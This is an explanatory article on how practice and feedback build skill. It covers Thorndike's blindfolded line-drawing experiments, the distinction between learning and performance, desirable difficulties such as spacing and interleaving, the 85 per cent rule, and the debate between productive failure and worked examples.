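# How struggle and fast feedback build skill, and why much knowledge work gives no clear signal of success

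## What do struggle, feedback and verification mean here?

Skill acquisition is the process by which practice enables a person to do something new, or to do something faster, more accurately or in more varied circumstances. The skill may be physical, like a tennis serve, or intellectual, like finding the flaw in a contract. Psychologists have studied the process since the late nineteenth century, and their accounts repeatedly say that the learner attempts something difficult and then finds out how the attempt went. Chess players and mathematics students find out quickly, but software designers, managers and policy analysts often wait years, and some never find out.

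### One loop, two cases

Effective practice tends to run in a loop. The learner makes an attempt, sees the result, compares it with some standard, and corrects something before trying again.

A chess player solving a tactics puzzle on a website has to find a winning sequence for White. The player sees a knight move that attacks the king and queen together, and plays it. The website immediately captures the knight with a pawn, then shows that White should first have sacrificed a rook to lure that pawn away. The player now knows that the knight move was the right idea but came too early, and that the mistake was not checking what the pawn guarded. The next puzzle appears a few seconds later.

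Suppose an engineer is dividing the program behind an online shop into parts, with one part for orders and another for payments, and puts the sales tax rules with payments. This is an attempt in the same sense as the knight move, but no comparable result follows. The program runs, and it would also have run with the tax rules elsewhere. A good division makes later changes easy, so the result that matters comes only when somebody asks for a change. Suppose the shop opens in a second country two years later, and a programmer has to edit eleven files to alter one tax rate. Even then the comparison lacks a standard, because nobody built the other version and nobody knows how many files it would have needed. The correction may also never reach the engineer, who may have changed jobs or may reasonably blame the colleague who added the discount codes.

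A verifier is any procedure, person or event that judges whether an attempt succeeded, such as a driving examiner. Chess has a built-in verifier because its rules determine who has won, but the engineer has to find a substitute. Automated tests run the program and compare its output with the expected answer. They take seconds, but they check whether the program works today, so they are at best a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for the quality of the design. A senior colleague can also review the plan, though that colleague's judgement developed through the same slow feedback loop. Verifiers differ in speed, cost, reliability and how much information they give the learner. A bare verdict shows that something went wrong, while corrective feedback at its best also shows how to fix it, as the website did with the rook sacrifice.

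Knowledge work is work whose main product is judgement, analysis, design or explanation. Much of it is more like the engineer's case than the chess player's, but some has excellent verifiers, as when a mathematician writes a proof for a computer to check. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments kind when their feedback is representative and accurate, and wicked when it is missing, biased or misleading.

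### Thorndike's lines

Edward Thorndike, the American psychologist who pioneered experiments on animal learning, at first thought that repetition by itself accounted for much of learning. The online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces his wording of two laws. Under the law of exercise, the more often someone makes a response in a situation, the stronger the connection between them becomes, other things being equal. Under the law of effect, satisfying consequences strengthen the connection and discomfort weakens it.

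Around 1930 Thorndike tested what repetition could do alone. In the best known of these experiments, he blindfolded people and asked them to draw many hundreds of 4-inch lines without telling them how long their lines were. If repetition stamped in habits, as his law of exercise held, the lengths each person drew most often at the start should have become even more frequent, and the lines more alike. According to Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, the favoured lengths did not take over and the lines did not usually become more uniform. When Thorndike told people the actual length of each line, they improved. He admitted that he had been wrong. According to Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, he then abandoned the law of exercise, or at least gave it a very minor place.

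A slightly earlier experiment of the same family left fuller numbers. Thorndike, Bregman and colleagues (1928), in *Adult Learning*, wanted a task so simple that past education would hardly matter, in order to compare twelve adults in their early twenties with twelve aged 35 or over. Each person, with eyes covered, drew lines of 3, 4, 5 or 6 inches on request. They drew 600 with no comment from the experimenter. On each of seven further days they drew another 600, and after every line the experimenter said "right" or "wrong", where "right" meant within a small fraction of an inch. A few days later came a last 600 with no comment. The share of lines within the allowed margin went as follows:

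| Group | Before any feedback | Seventh day of feedback | Some days later, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 20–24 | 11.4% | 59% | 30% |
| Aged 35 or over | 15.0% | 49% | 21% |

The evidence that repetition alone fails comes from the 4-inch experiment, since nobody in this one drew thousands of lines without feedback. The table shows how much people can improve when they hear only one word after each attempt, with no information about the size or direction of their error. The last column shows that once the announcements stopped, the younger group kept about two fifths of its gain and the older group less than a fifth. Some of the loss may be forgetting. People may also have been relying on the announcements to adjust from one line to the next, so that part of the improvement was never a lasting skill. Longer training could produce skill that lasts better. After drawing 4,500 lines of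 each length with feedback, one participant drew 3-inch lines without it and missed by 0.11 inches on average, compared with 0.82 before training.

### Performance and learning

*Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments on the difference between the two. Performance is the temporary level of behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during practice or just after it. Learning is the relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer. Pan and Bjork (2020) define retention as keeping knowledge and skill over weeks, months and years, and transfer as being able to apply them in relevant situations unlike those of the training. By these definitions, the younger adults' 59 per cent measures performance. Their 30 per cent comes closer to measuring learning, but the delay was only a few days, and transfer wasn't tested because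 the four lengths were the same as in training.

Performance and learning often do not rise together, so a teacher cannot reliably judge learning from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1979 experiment by John Shea and Robyn Morgan in which participants learned three patterns of arm movement. Each pattern involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order, as fast as possible. Everyone practised each pattern 18 times. One group finished all 18 trials of a pattern before starting the next (blocked practice), while the other practised the three patterns in an unpredictable order (random practice).

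Both groups practised for the same amount of time. The blocked group was faster during practice, so a coach who watched only that would have chosen the schedule that taught less. Shea and Morgan tested everyone again after ten minutes and after ten days, and the people who had practised in random order did better overall. Their advantage was largest when the test mixed the patterns, but it appeared even when the test came in blocks, the format the other group had trained in. The random group was also better at a new pattern that nobody had practised, so the benefit extended to transfer.

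People and animals can also learn without their performance showing it. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik (1930) put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never did, and one did only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Its errors then fell at once to about the level of the rats that had always had food. The third group had been learning the maze all along, but without food it had no reason to show it.

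This result limits what one can conclude from Thorndike's experiment with blindfolded line drawing. The rats learned without a reward, but they still had information, since every corridor either led on or came to a dead end. Thorndike's participants could feel their arms move but had nothing to compare that feeling with. The safer reading of the two experiments is that practice needs some information about results, which need not come from a prize, a mark or a teacher.

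It follows from the distinction that a trial of any teaching method has to include an unaided test, one that learners take without the help they had in practice, and preferably after a delay. The help might be a blocked schedule, a tutor's hints or a computer program. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, puts the point in symbols for people who work with AI assistants. Let Y be the output that somebody produces with the assistant, and let K₀ and K₁ be what the same person can do without it, before and after a period of use. Learning is then the difference

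ΔK = K₁ − K₀

and nobody can work it out from a rise in Y. A better essay written with help is compatible with a writer who has improved, stayed the same or got worse.

### Effect sizes

Shea and Morgan measured seconds, Thorndike measured inches, and most classroom experiments measure marks. To compare results across such different scales, researchers divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation, which is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The quotient is an effect size, usually written d:

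d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose two classes practise algebra in different ways and sit the same unaided test a month later. Class A averages 75 marks and class B averages 70, with a standard deviation of 10 in each class. The effect size d is then (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. If the marks follow a bell curve, the average student in class A did better than about 69 per cent of class B. If the standard deviation were 20 instead, d would be 0.25 and the average student in class A would have done better than about 60 per cent of class B. Some papers report g, which is nearly the same as d but includes a correction for small samples.

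An effect size doesn't show what the test measured or when it was given. Blocked practice could be ahead by half a standard deviation on the last day of training, and random practice ahead by the same amount ten days later. These effects are equally large but support opposite advice. An effect size also depends on who took part. A five-mark difference gives a larger effect size in a selective school, where students' scores vary less, than in a mixed one.

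### Where "productive struggle" comes from

The term "productive struggle" comes from research on school mathematics. According to Dasey's *Productive Struggle is Misunderstood*, James Hiebert and Douglas Grouws defined it in 2007 as the effort a student spends to make sense of something that is not yet clear. They meant working out how the ideas in a problem connect, rather than reaching the answer by the quickest route. The definition has two conditions that later users tend to drop. First, the effort has to aim at understanding, so drilling multiplication facts does not count, however tiring it is. Second, the problem has to be within the student's reach, and Hiebert and Grouws explicitly excluded needless frustration and problems that are too hard. Hiroko Warshauer later studied such struggles in middle-school mathematics lessons, and the National Council of Teachers of Mathematics, the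 American teachers' association, made support for productive struggle one of its recommended practices.

People have since come to use the words more loosely. Dasey, a consultant who writes about education, thinks they were too ordinary to hold a technical meaning, and that many people now take them to mean that hard work is how one learns. Bellwether's *Productive Struggle* (2025), a report on AI in schools from an American education nonprofit, uses them loosely too. It presents productive struggle, desirable difficulties and the zone of proximal development as names for much the same thing, though they only overlap. A desirable difficulty is a condition that makes practice harder, and often makes performance worse at the time, but improves later retention or transfer. Shea and Morgan's random schedule was one, and it did not require learners to make sense of anything. The zone of proximal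 development, a term from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, covers what learners can manage with help but not yet alone, whether or not they struggle.

Productive struggle here means effort on a task just beyond present ability that leaves the learner better able to do or understand it. This definition covers work outside school, but it excludes grit and mere hardship. Grit, the psychologist Angela Duckworth's word for perseverance and passion in pursuit of long-term goals, describes a person over years rather than their work on a particular task. A very gritty student can spend a whole term copying out worked solutions without any productive struggle. Hardship such as a noisy room or a badly worded question makes work harder without making anyone better at it, and so does a problem that needs calculus for a student who has never studied it. Bellwether agrees, at least on this point,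 and warns that struggle for its own sake can deter learning.

If struggle counts as productive only when learning follows, then the central claim, that productive struggle leads to learning, is true by definition. Thorndike's critics found a similar circularity in his law of effect. As Postman explains, if watching an animal learn is the only way to find out whether a consequence satisfies it, then satisfaction cannot explain the learning. The remedy is to predict which tasks and conditions should help, then test learners afterwards without aid.

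That remedy requires a test that somebody can mark. Dasey observes that most experiments on productive struggle have studied the special case of productive failure, in which learners attempt a problem before a teacher explains the method. The topics in these experiments, of which standard deviation is typical, have a right answer and a known way of reaching it. The engineer deciding where to put the tax rules has neither, so these findings apply to that kind of decision only by analogy.

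## Why does harder practice often teach more?

The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions like Shea and Morgan's random schedule. Much of the research concerns four of them: recalling material instead of rereading it, spreading practice over time, mixing different kinds of problems, and producing an answer before seeing it.

### Recalling instead of rereading

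Students often revise by rereading. To test whether trying to remember works better, Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, had 120 undergraduates read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then spent another seven minutes on each passage, rereading one and writing down everything they could remember of the other, without being told what they had left out.

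On that first attempt they recalled about 70 per cent of the ideas. Students who took a final test five minutes later remembered 81 per cent of the passage they had reread and 75 per cent of the one they had tried to recall. The order was reversed for students tested after two days, who remembered 54 per cent of the reread passage and 68 per cent of the recalled one. Those tested after a week remembered 42 and 56 per cent.

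An extra chance to study cannot explain why the test helped in these results. Rereading showed the students the whole passage again, while trying to recall it could bring back only the 70 per cent they still remembered.

In a second experiment, 180 students worked on one passage through four periods, each spent either reading or recalling:

| Schedule | Average number of readings | Recall after 5 minutes | Recall after a week |
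|---|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one of recall | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

Some of the 21-point gap after a week may come from extra study time. A reading period lasted five minutes and a recall period ten, so the students who recalled three times spent 35 minutes on the passage, while those who only read spent 20. The first experiment gave both groups equal time, so its 14-point gap is the safer estimate. In both experiments, the final test had the same form as the recall practice, so the results show better retention but not whether the learning transfers to other kinds of tasks.

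In a review from the same year, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) separate the direct effects of testing on memory from indirect ones, such as the extra studying that regular tests can prompt. The students who practised recall never saw the passage again after a recall attempt, so the benefit must have come from recalling. One proposed reason is that recall practises the skill people will need later, according to *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, a news article from WashU, where the two psychologists worked. Rereading instead practises recognising a text that is in front of the reader.

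### Storage strength and retrieval strength

A broader explanation has to account for the reversal between five minutes and two days. Bjork and Bjork proposed one in 1992 and revisit it in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice* (2020). They called it a new theory of disuse, after another of Thorndike's laws, which held that habits fade without practice. The Bjorks agreed that use keeps memories accessible, but they argued that people lose access to unused memories, which remain stored and do not decay.

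In the theory, every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well someone has learned a thing, which depends on how many connections it has with other things they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it comes to mind at the moment, given the cues around. The number of the bay where a driver parked this morning has high retrieval strength but low storage strength, so the driver will forget it by next week. The name of a primary school teacher may have low retrieval strength but high storage strength, so the driver cannot recall it but, after hearing it once, will remember it for months. Performance depends only on retrieval strength, so it is a poor guide to learning.

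When people study or recall something, its retrieval strength rises more if its storage strength is already high, which is why relearning is quick. But its storage strength rises less if its retrieval strength is already high, so practice adds little lasting learning while the material is still fresh. The same practice adds more after some forgetting.

When people reread a passage about sea otters two minutes after first reading it, the material is still fresh in their memory. Rereading then raises retrieval strength, which explains why rereaders are ahead after five minutes, but it adds little of the storage strength that would slow later forgetting. The Bjorks also hold that retrieving a memory strengthens it more than seeing the material again does.

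However, nobody can observe storage strength directly. Researchers infer it from how slowly people forget and how fast they relearn, which are the results the theory is meant to explain. The two rules also give the direction of an effect but not its size, so a student who accepts them still doesn't know whether to wait a day or a month before revising.

### Spacing practice over time

Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, measured how long learners should wait between study sessions. They taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts online, such as that Norway eats the most spicy Mexican food in Europe. Everybody practised until they had answered each question correctly once. After a gap of 0 to 105 days, they went through the list twice more and saw the right answer each time. They took the final test 7 to 350 days after this second session. The second session always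 contained the same number of questions, so people with longer gaps did not get more practice.

| Time from second session to final test | Best gap among those tried | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 77% |

The gains are relative, so a gain of 111 per cent means that people recalled more than twice as much. Across the four delays, the best gap raised recall by 64 per cent (d = 1.1) with the same practice in the second session. Recall fell again when the gap was longer than the best one.

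The best gap depends on how long the learner wants to remember. Cepeda and his co-authors fitted curves to the results and estimated the best gap at about 3 days for a test a week later and about 27 days for a test nearly a year later. These are 43 and 8 per cent of the delay, so the best gap isn't a fixed proportion of the delay either. An earlier review, *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks* (Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues, 2006), gathered 839 measurements of the spacing effect from 317 experiments, but very few of the reports it examined had tested anyone more than a week after the last session.

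The rise and fall in recall also helps to choose between explanations. Both halves fit the idea that the second session helps when it reminds the learner of the first. The reminder does more good if it takes some effort, but after too long a gap the learner has forgotten the first session and can't be reminded of it. The Bjorks' second rule accounts only for the rise, since taken alone it would favour ever longer gaps. An older idea was that an immediate repetition fails because the fact is still in short-term memory and the learner barely processes it again. This cannot explain why a gap of 21 days beats one of 7, because short-term memory lasts only seconds or minutes.

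### Mixing different kinds of problem

In an ordinary mathematics assignment, ten problems in a row need the same method, so students know which method to use before they read the question. Interleaving mixes the problems so that neighbouring ones need different methods. Students then have to choose a method for each problem, as they must in an examination.

Bjork and Bjork (2011), in *Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way*, give two explanations of why interleaving helps. The first is that mixing makes learners notice how similar things differ. In an experiment by Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork, people studied six paintings by each of twelve artists and later tried to identify who had painted some new ones. They did better when the artists' paintings had been mixed together, even though seeing one artist's paintings in a row should make that artist's style easier to spot. The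 second is that a learner who does A, then B, then A again has to recall the procedure for A, while one who repeats A does not. On this account, interleaving is partly a form of spacing and retrieval.

The strongest classroom result comes from a Florida trial by Doug Rohrer and colleagues with 787 seventh-grade students in 54 classes. They randomly assigned the classes to four months of mostly interleaved or mostly blocked practice, using the same problems in a different order. All the students then did a review assignment and took an unannounced test a month later. The interleaved classes scored 61 per cent and the blocked classes 38 per cent, an effect size of d = 0.83, according to IES's *An Efficacy Study of Interleaved Mathematics Practice* (2016), the grant record from the US government agency that funded the trial. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US government service, gave the design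 its top rating in its 2020 review of *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Interleaved Mathematics Practice*.

Later trials have found much smaller effects. Matlen's *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice* reports preliminary results from a repetition of the Florida trial across eight school districts. The 813 students, in 51 classes, practised on an online platform for a full year and took a test that Matlen's team had developed with Rohrer. The interleaved classes were ahead by g = 0.18, less than a quarter of the original effect and just short of statistical significance. The estimate may change because a third group of students has yet to be added.

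*A Year of Desirable Difficulties* (Kremer, Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023) followed fifth-grade classes in Nigerian private schools for a school year. The interleaved classes were 0.28 standard deviations ahead on end-of-term tests of that term's topics, but 0.03 ahead on a test of the whole year's material, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Kremer and his colleagues would have expected a lead of 0.24 based on the end-of-term gains.

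Pupils in both groups had weekly revision lessons and sat tests in the middle and at the end of every term, so they were already getting a good deal of spacing and retrieval. This may have let the blocked classes catch up. If so, interleaving adds most where a course offers little review. Kremer and colleagues also caution that they cannot rule out a moderate benefit over the year. Even so, the three trials together suggest that 0.83 is the top of the range, and that a good result after one month is weak evidence of a benefit at the end of the year.

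### Guessing first and being wrong

People usually remember an answer better if they produced it than if they read it. Psychologists call this the generation effect. Bjork and Bjork conclude that a learner who looks up something they could have worked out misses a chance to learn. The effect of trying and getting the answer wrong is less obvious.

Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork studied this in 2009 with questions that people were almost certain to get wrong. In some experiments, participants saw a word such as "whale" and guessed which loosely related word went with it (in this case, "mammal"). The researchers discarded the few correct guesses. People who guessed wrong and then saw the answer remembered it better than people who saw both words together from the start. A likely reason is that guessing brings related knowledge to mind, such as the sea, fish and blubber, and people can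 then connect the right answer to it.

A person's own wrong answer usually helps them remember the right one, provided that corrective feedback follows, according to research summarised by Metcalfe et al. (2024). Early learning theorists such as B. F. Skinner had expected that making an error would entrench it. The Nigerian and American trials offer at most weak support for the role of feedback, since they varied the order of problems and not the correction. Roediger and Karpicke's results show that recall can help even without feedback, but their students had read the passage and were mostly right, whereas someone who guesses wrongly and never hears the answer practises only the mistake.

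Many theories of learning explain the value of mistakes through prediction error, the difference between what a learner expected and what happened. A simple version is

δ = r − E[r]

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, E[r] is how likely the learner thought a correct answer was, and the learner changes in proportion to δ. Someone who is 90 per cent sure and turns out to be wrong has a prediction error of −0.9. For someone who was tossing a coin it is −0.5, and for someone who was 90 per cent sure and right it is only 0.1.

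Janet Metcalfe's 2017 review, *Learning from Errors*, reports that people are more likely to correct mistakes they were confident about, even though firm beliefs might seem harder to change. In many experiments, participants answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence, saw the right answers and later retook the test. The finding is known as the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that people pay closer attention to an answer that surprises them. Another is that people tend to be confident in subjects they know well, so they can connect a new fact to more of what they already know. The effect may not apply to a manager's confident view of why a product failed, because participants were shown answers they had no reason to dispute, while the manager has no such answer to check against.

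### The 85 per cent rule

*The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* (Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues, 2019) explains why, for one simple type of task, the best practice is not the kind that produces the most errors, even if errors teach.

Suppose a learner watches a cloud of moving dots and has to decide whether they are drifting left or right. Let Δ stand for how clear the drift is, so that a larger Δ means an easier task. The learner does not perceive Δ exactly. Perception adds random noise that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the learner answers wrongly whenever the noise is large enough to reverse the apparent direction. Write β = 1/σ for the learner's precision, which is their skill at the task. The probability of an error is then

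error rate = Φ(−βΔ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Errors become rarer as the task gets easier or the learner gets better.

Learning means raising β. Wilson and colleagues assume that the learner improves by gradient descent, which means adjusting in whatever direction reduces errors, and faster where the error rate responds more steeply. How steeply it falls as precision rises is

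Δ φ(βΔ)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The trainer cannot choose β, which is whatever the learner has reached, but can choose Δ. To find the best choice, differentiate with respect to Δ and set the result to zero:

φ(βΔ) × (1 − β²Δ²) = 0

This holds when βΔ = 1. The error rate is then Φ(−1), or 15.87 per cent, so the learner should be right about 85 per cent of the time. Putting other values into the same formula shows how much a trainer loses by missing the target:

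| βΔ | Errors | Speed of learning, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 73% |
| 1 | 16% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 80% |
| 2 | 2% | 45% |

When a task is very hard, the learner is close to guessing, so slightly better perception changes few answers. When it is very easy, nearly all the answers are already right. In between, a little more precision would turn many near misses into correct answers. Learning is almost as fast at difficulties near the best one, so a trainer who aims for 85 per cent correct answers and gets 75 loses only about a tenth of the speed.

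Since the best Δ equals 1/β, the task has to get harder as the learner improves. If the error rate stays constant, precision grows roughly with the square root of practice time. It grows far more slowly if the difficulty stays constant, because the learner soon makes too few errors to learn from.

The figure of 85 per cent assumes that there are two possible answers, that the learner finds out after each attempt whether the choice was right, that a single quantity describes difficulty, and that practice only reduces the noise in the learner's perception. If large misperceptions are more common than under a bell curve, the best accuracy for learning drops to 82 or 75 per cent, depending on the shape of the noise. For an ideal learner who forgets nothing and weighs all the evidence correctly, the order of easy and hard examples makes no difference. Wilson and colleagues checked the rule in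 simulations, using two artificial neural networks and a model of how monkeys learn to judge moving dots, but left tests on living learners to future work.

An essay meets hardly any of these conditions. It isn't right or wrong, so a writer has no error rate to hold at 16 per cent, and can't make the next essay slightly harder in the one respect that matters. The engineer who has to place the tax rules makes perhaps a few such decisions a year and almost never learns whether they were right. The rule also maximises the speed of improvement during training, and doesn't address how much of that improvement remains a month later. It may still be true of such work that practice teaches little when success is nearly certain or mostly luck, and that a good trainer keeps raising the level.

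### When difficulty does harm

The term "desirable difficulty" risks being circular, as "productive struggle" did, because any difficulty that fails to help can be relabelled undesirable afterwards. Bjork and Bjork (2020) therefore welcome a proposal by Nicola Hodges and Keith Lohse for recognising useful difficulties in advance. A difficulty should be relevant to the task, something the learner is not already doing, and something the learner can overcome.

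Difficulty is relevant only when the extra effort goes into the skill being learned. For a medical student learning to read chest X-rays, a program that mixes cases of pneumonia and heart failure makes the work harder in a way that trains the student to tell the two conditions apart. A program that takes forty seconds to load each image also makes the work harder, but the wait doesn't improve the student's ability to read X-rays.

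Whether a learner can overcome a difficulty depends mostly on what they already know. Bjork (2016), in *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning*, gives the example of generation. Asking someone to produce a procedure helps only if their prior knowledge and the available cues equip them to succeed. Otherwise it becomes an undesirable difficulty. This condition is slightly too strict, as the wrong guesses about whales show. The later article by the Bjorks also counts an attempt as useful if it calls up relevant parts of the answer, which prepares the learner for later study. A beginner who has never met integration cannot recall even parts of the answers to a page of integrals.

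The same exercise can therefore suit one student and defeat another, and it is easy to misjudge which. In the Nigerian schools, interleaving raised the end-of-term test scores of pupils one standard deviation below the average by 0.54 standard deviations, about twice the overall effect. The strongest pupils gained little or nothing. The mixed problems came only from lessons the class had already had, so they were probably within the weaker pupils' reach. The strongest pupils may already have been choosing the right method without help from the order of the problems, in which case mixing the problems added no new difficulty for them.

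## Should learners struggle before they are taught?

In productive failure, teachers let a class attempt a problem before explaining the method. This risks more time than guessing which word goes with "whale", where a wrong answer wastes only a few seconds. Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, developed the approach. Its best-known opponents, including the Australian educational psychologist John Sweller, hold that beginners should see the method first.

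### The three strikers

Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, describe a trial with 133 ninth-grade students in Singapore who had never studied the standard deviation. Some classes began with a table of the goals that three football strikers had scored in each of 20 seasons. The students had forty minutes to invent a formula for consistency, without guidance from the teacher, to help a club's managers hire the most consistent striker.

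Kapur had chosen the numbers so that the obvious formulas would fail. The first three rows below are ideas that a student might well try, worked out from the table of goals:

| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average goals per season | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Best season minus worst | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of differences from the average | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average change from one season to the next | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
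| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

The differences from the average always add up to zero because good and bad seasons cancel out, so the result is a three-way tie. Students can see without a teacher that this is no use to the managers. The average change between seasons looks more promising, but it depends on the order of the seasons. Arwen seems nearly as erratic as Right only because Arwen's better and worse seasons alternate.

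The groups came up with six solutions on average, drawing on averages, graphs and differences. No group found the standard deviation or any other formula that worked. The teacher then compared the students' solutions with one another and taught the standard one:

σ = √( Σ(x − m)² / N )

Here x is the number of goals in a season, m is the player's average and N is the number of seasons. Squaring the differences stops them from cancelling out, and dividing by N makes it fair to compare a long career with a short one. Finally, the students solved three more problems for practice.

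The comparison classes had the same teacher and the same four 50-minute periods. The teacher explained the formula through worked examples, each followed by a similar problem and a discussion of the students' errors. The students then used the formula to solve the striker problem and did the same three practice problems.

Everyone took a test the next day. The classes that had started with the problem did better at explaining why the formula takes the form it does and at correcting faulty versions of it. They also did better on questions about normalisation, a related idea neither group had studied. Both groups calculated standard deviations about equally well.

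The trial compared whole classes at a single school, so the classes may have differed in other ways. A test after one day is also weak evidence of how much students would retain. Students who produced more solutions learned more, but keenness or ability in mathematics might explain both.

### Why a failed attempt might prepare someone to learn

Kapur and Roll's explanation starts from what students already know. Students who have tried averages and differences have both ideas in mind when the teacher subtracts the average from each score. They have also seen the limits of those ideas. Because their differences have just added up to zero, they know why the teacher squares them, a step that may look arbitrary to students who have only heard a lecture.

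Comparing several failed attempts also helps learners notice the deep features of the concept, those that would matter equally if the table showed rainfall instead of goals. Any measure of spread, for example, must account for distance from a centre and the number of observations. In the lesson that follows, learners see how the formula combines these features.

The explanation implies that the problem must allow several approaches, need little calculation, and let students make some progress even if they never finish. Kapur and Roll want no outside feedback at this stage, but they rely on students noticing when an answer looks wrong, as with the three-way tie. The problem therefore needs to give students a rough way to check their own answers, which takes work to design. Kapur and Roll say a good task often needs two or three rounds of revision, and they recommend the method for three to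 five key ideas a semester, not for every lesson.

It is less clear that students have to make the attempts themselves. In *Preparatory effects of problem solving versus studying examples prior to instruction*, Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel note that there is no conclusive evidence that the benefit comes from students generating their own solutions.

### The results of 166 comparisons

Sinha and Kapur (2021), in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works*, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies between students who tried a problem before being taught and students who were taught first. The problem-first students scored higher on tests of conceptual knowledge and transfer (g = 0.36, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). If scores follow a bell curve, the average problem-first student did better than about 64 per cent of those taught first. There was no detectable difference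 on tests of procedure, such as calculating a standard deviation (g = −0.03).

Not every lesson that opens with a problem counts as productive failure, so Sinha and Kapur scored each study on seven features of the design. In studies that followed the design closely, the effect ranged from 0.37 to 0.58. Effects were larger when lessons built on the students' own solutions, when students worked in groups, when there was evidence that they had produced several solutions, and when discussion replaced a one-way lecture. Some of these conditions are hard to arrange in a university. *Problem-solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) notes that teaching conditions there complicate the design.

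The advantage did not extend to pupils in grades two to five, whose average effect of −0.09 slightly favoured instruction first. Instruction first also did slightly better for general skills, such as designing a fair experiment. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons concerned mathematics or physics, and most participants were in grades six to ten or at university. Evidence from the humanities and from working professionals is scarce. A 2025 paper by Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara on teaching Python describes the method as still at an early stage in computing education.

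The higher figures for close adherence call for some caution, because the most faithful versions of productive failure have mostly been tested in less rigorous studies. Studies that randomly assigned students and changed only the order had, on average, 32 per cent of the design's features, compared with 77 per cent for studies of whole classes, in which the teacher or the materials might also differ. However, Sinha and Kapur found no sign that the type of study changed the link between adherence and effect.

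Kapur was also assessing his own method, and Sinha and Kapur's search covered only papers that cited his work, so it could have missed experiments on the same question from other research traditions. Their correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, raised the estimate to 0.87. The uncorrected estimate of 0.36 is safer because the correction uses only statistically significant results and therefore describes only the studies that found an effect.

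Helping students through the first phase makes little difference. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper from ETH Zurich, compared plain problem solving before instruction with a scaffolded version, in which students get hints or other support. The difference was g = −0.08, which slightly favours scaffolding but is not significant, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.04. A further analysis gave a 99 per cent probability that the true difference is smaller than 0.2. The paper also compared plain problem solving with other kinds of preparation, such as studying a worked example. Problem solving led by 0.22, but the interval again included zero.

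Most of that support had steered students towards the right answer. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), a doctoral thesis from the same university, tested hints that steered some students towards poor solutions instead. Those students seemed to understand more, and to transfer more of what they had learned, than students steered towards good solutions. Both groups did better than students without hints, a result the pooled studies gave no reason to expect.

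### The case for teaching first

The best-known argument against letting beginners work things out for themselves is Kirschner, Sweller and Clark's *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). It relies on the difference between working memory, which holds whatever a person is consciously thinking about, and long-term memory, which holds what they have learned. Working memory loses almost all new information within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. It can hold perhaps seven new items, or four by a later estimate, and only two or three when the person has to do something with them. These limits don't apply to familiar material, which people can retrieve from long-term memory in large amounts.

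Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on working memory. A beginner who has to solve a(x + b) = c for x without a method must keep in mind the equation, the goal, the difference between them and the moves that might reduce that difference. This search may lead to the answer and still teach very little, because it takes up the working memory the beginner would need to notice which move works for which kind of equation.

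A worked example removes the search by showing every step:

x + b = c/a

x = c/a − b

The student can now focus on why the division comes before the subtraction. In experiments that Sweller and Graham Cooper published in the 1980s, algebra students learned more from studying worked examples than from solving the equivalent problems. Other researchers have repeated this result, known as the worked-example effect, with many kinds of learners and materials.

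Kirschner and colleagues support the argument with results from other settings. David Klahr and Milena Nigam found in 2004 that far more children learned a scientific skill from direct instruction than from discovery, and that the few who did discover it showed no sign of having learned it better. A 1993 review found that students at medical schools that taught through patients' problems got better ratings for clinical work, but scored lower in basic science and ordered more unnecessary tests.

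Richard Clark, one of the three authors, had earlier reviewed about 70 studies of how different students respond to different teaching. In several of them, weaker students who got little guidance scored lower after the course than before it. Weaker students who chose the less guided version of a course also tended to enjoy it, even though they learned less, so a teacher who relied on their satisfaction would have misjudged how well the course worked.

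Worked examples help less as learners improve, and eventually learners do better solving problems themselves. Someone who can already solve the equation gains nothing from reading each step, and checking the steps against what they know uses up working memory. Sweller and his colleagues call this the expertise reversal effect. A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, summarised in Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, gathered 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. Beginners learned about half a standard deviation more with a high level of support, while more knowledgeable learners did better with less support.

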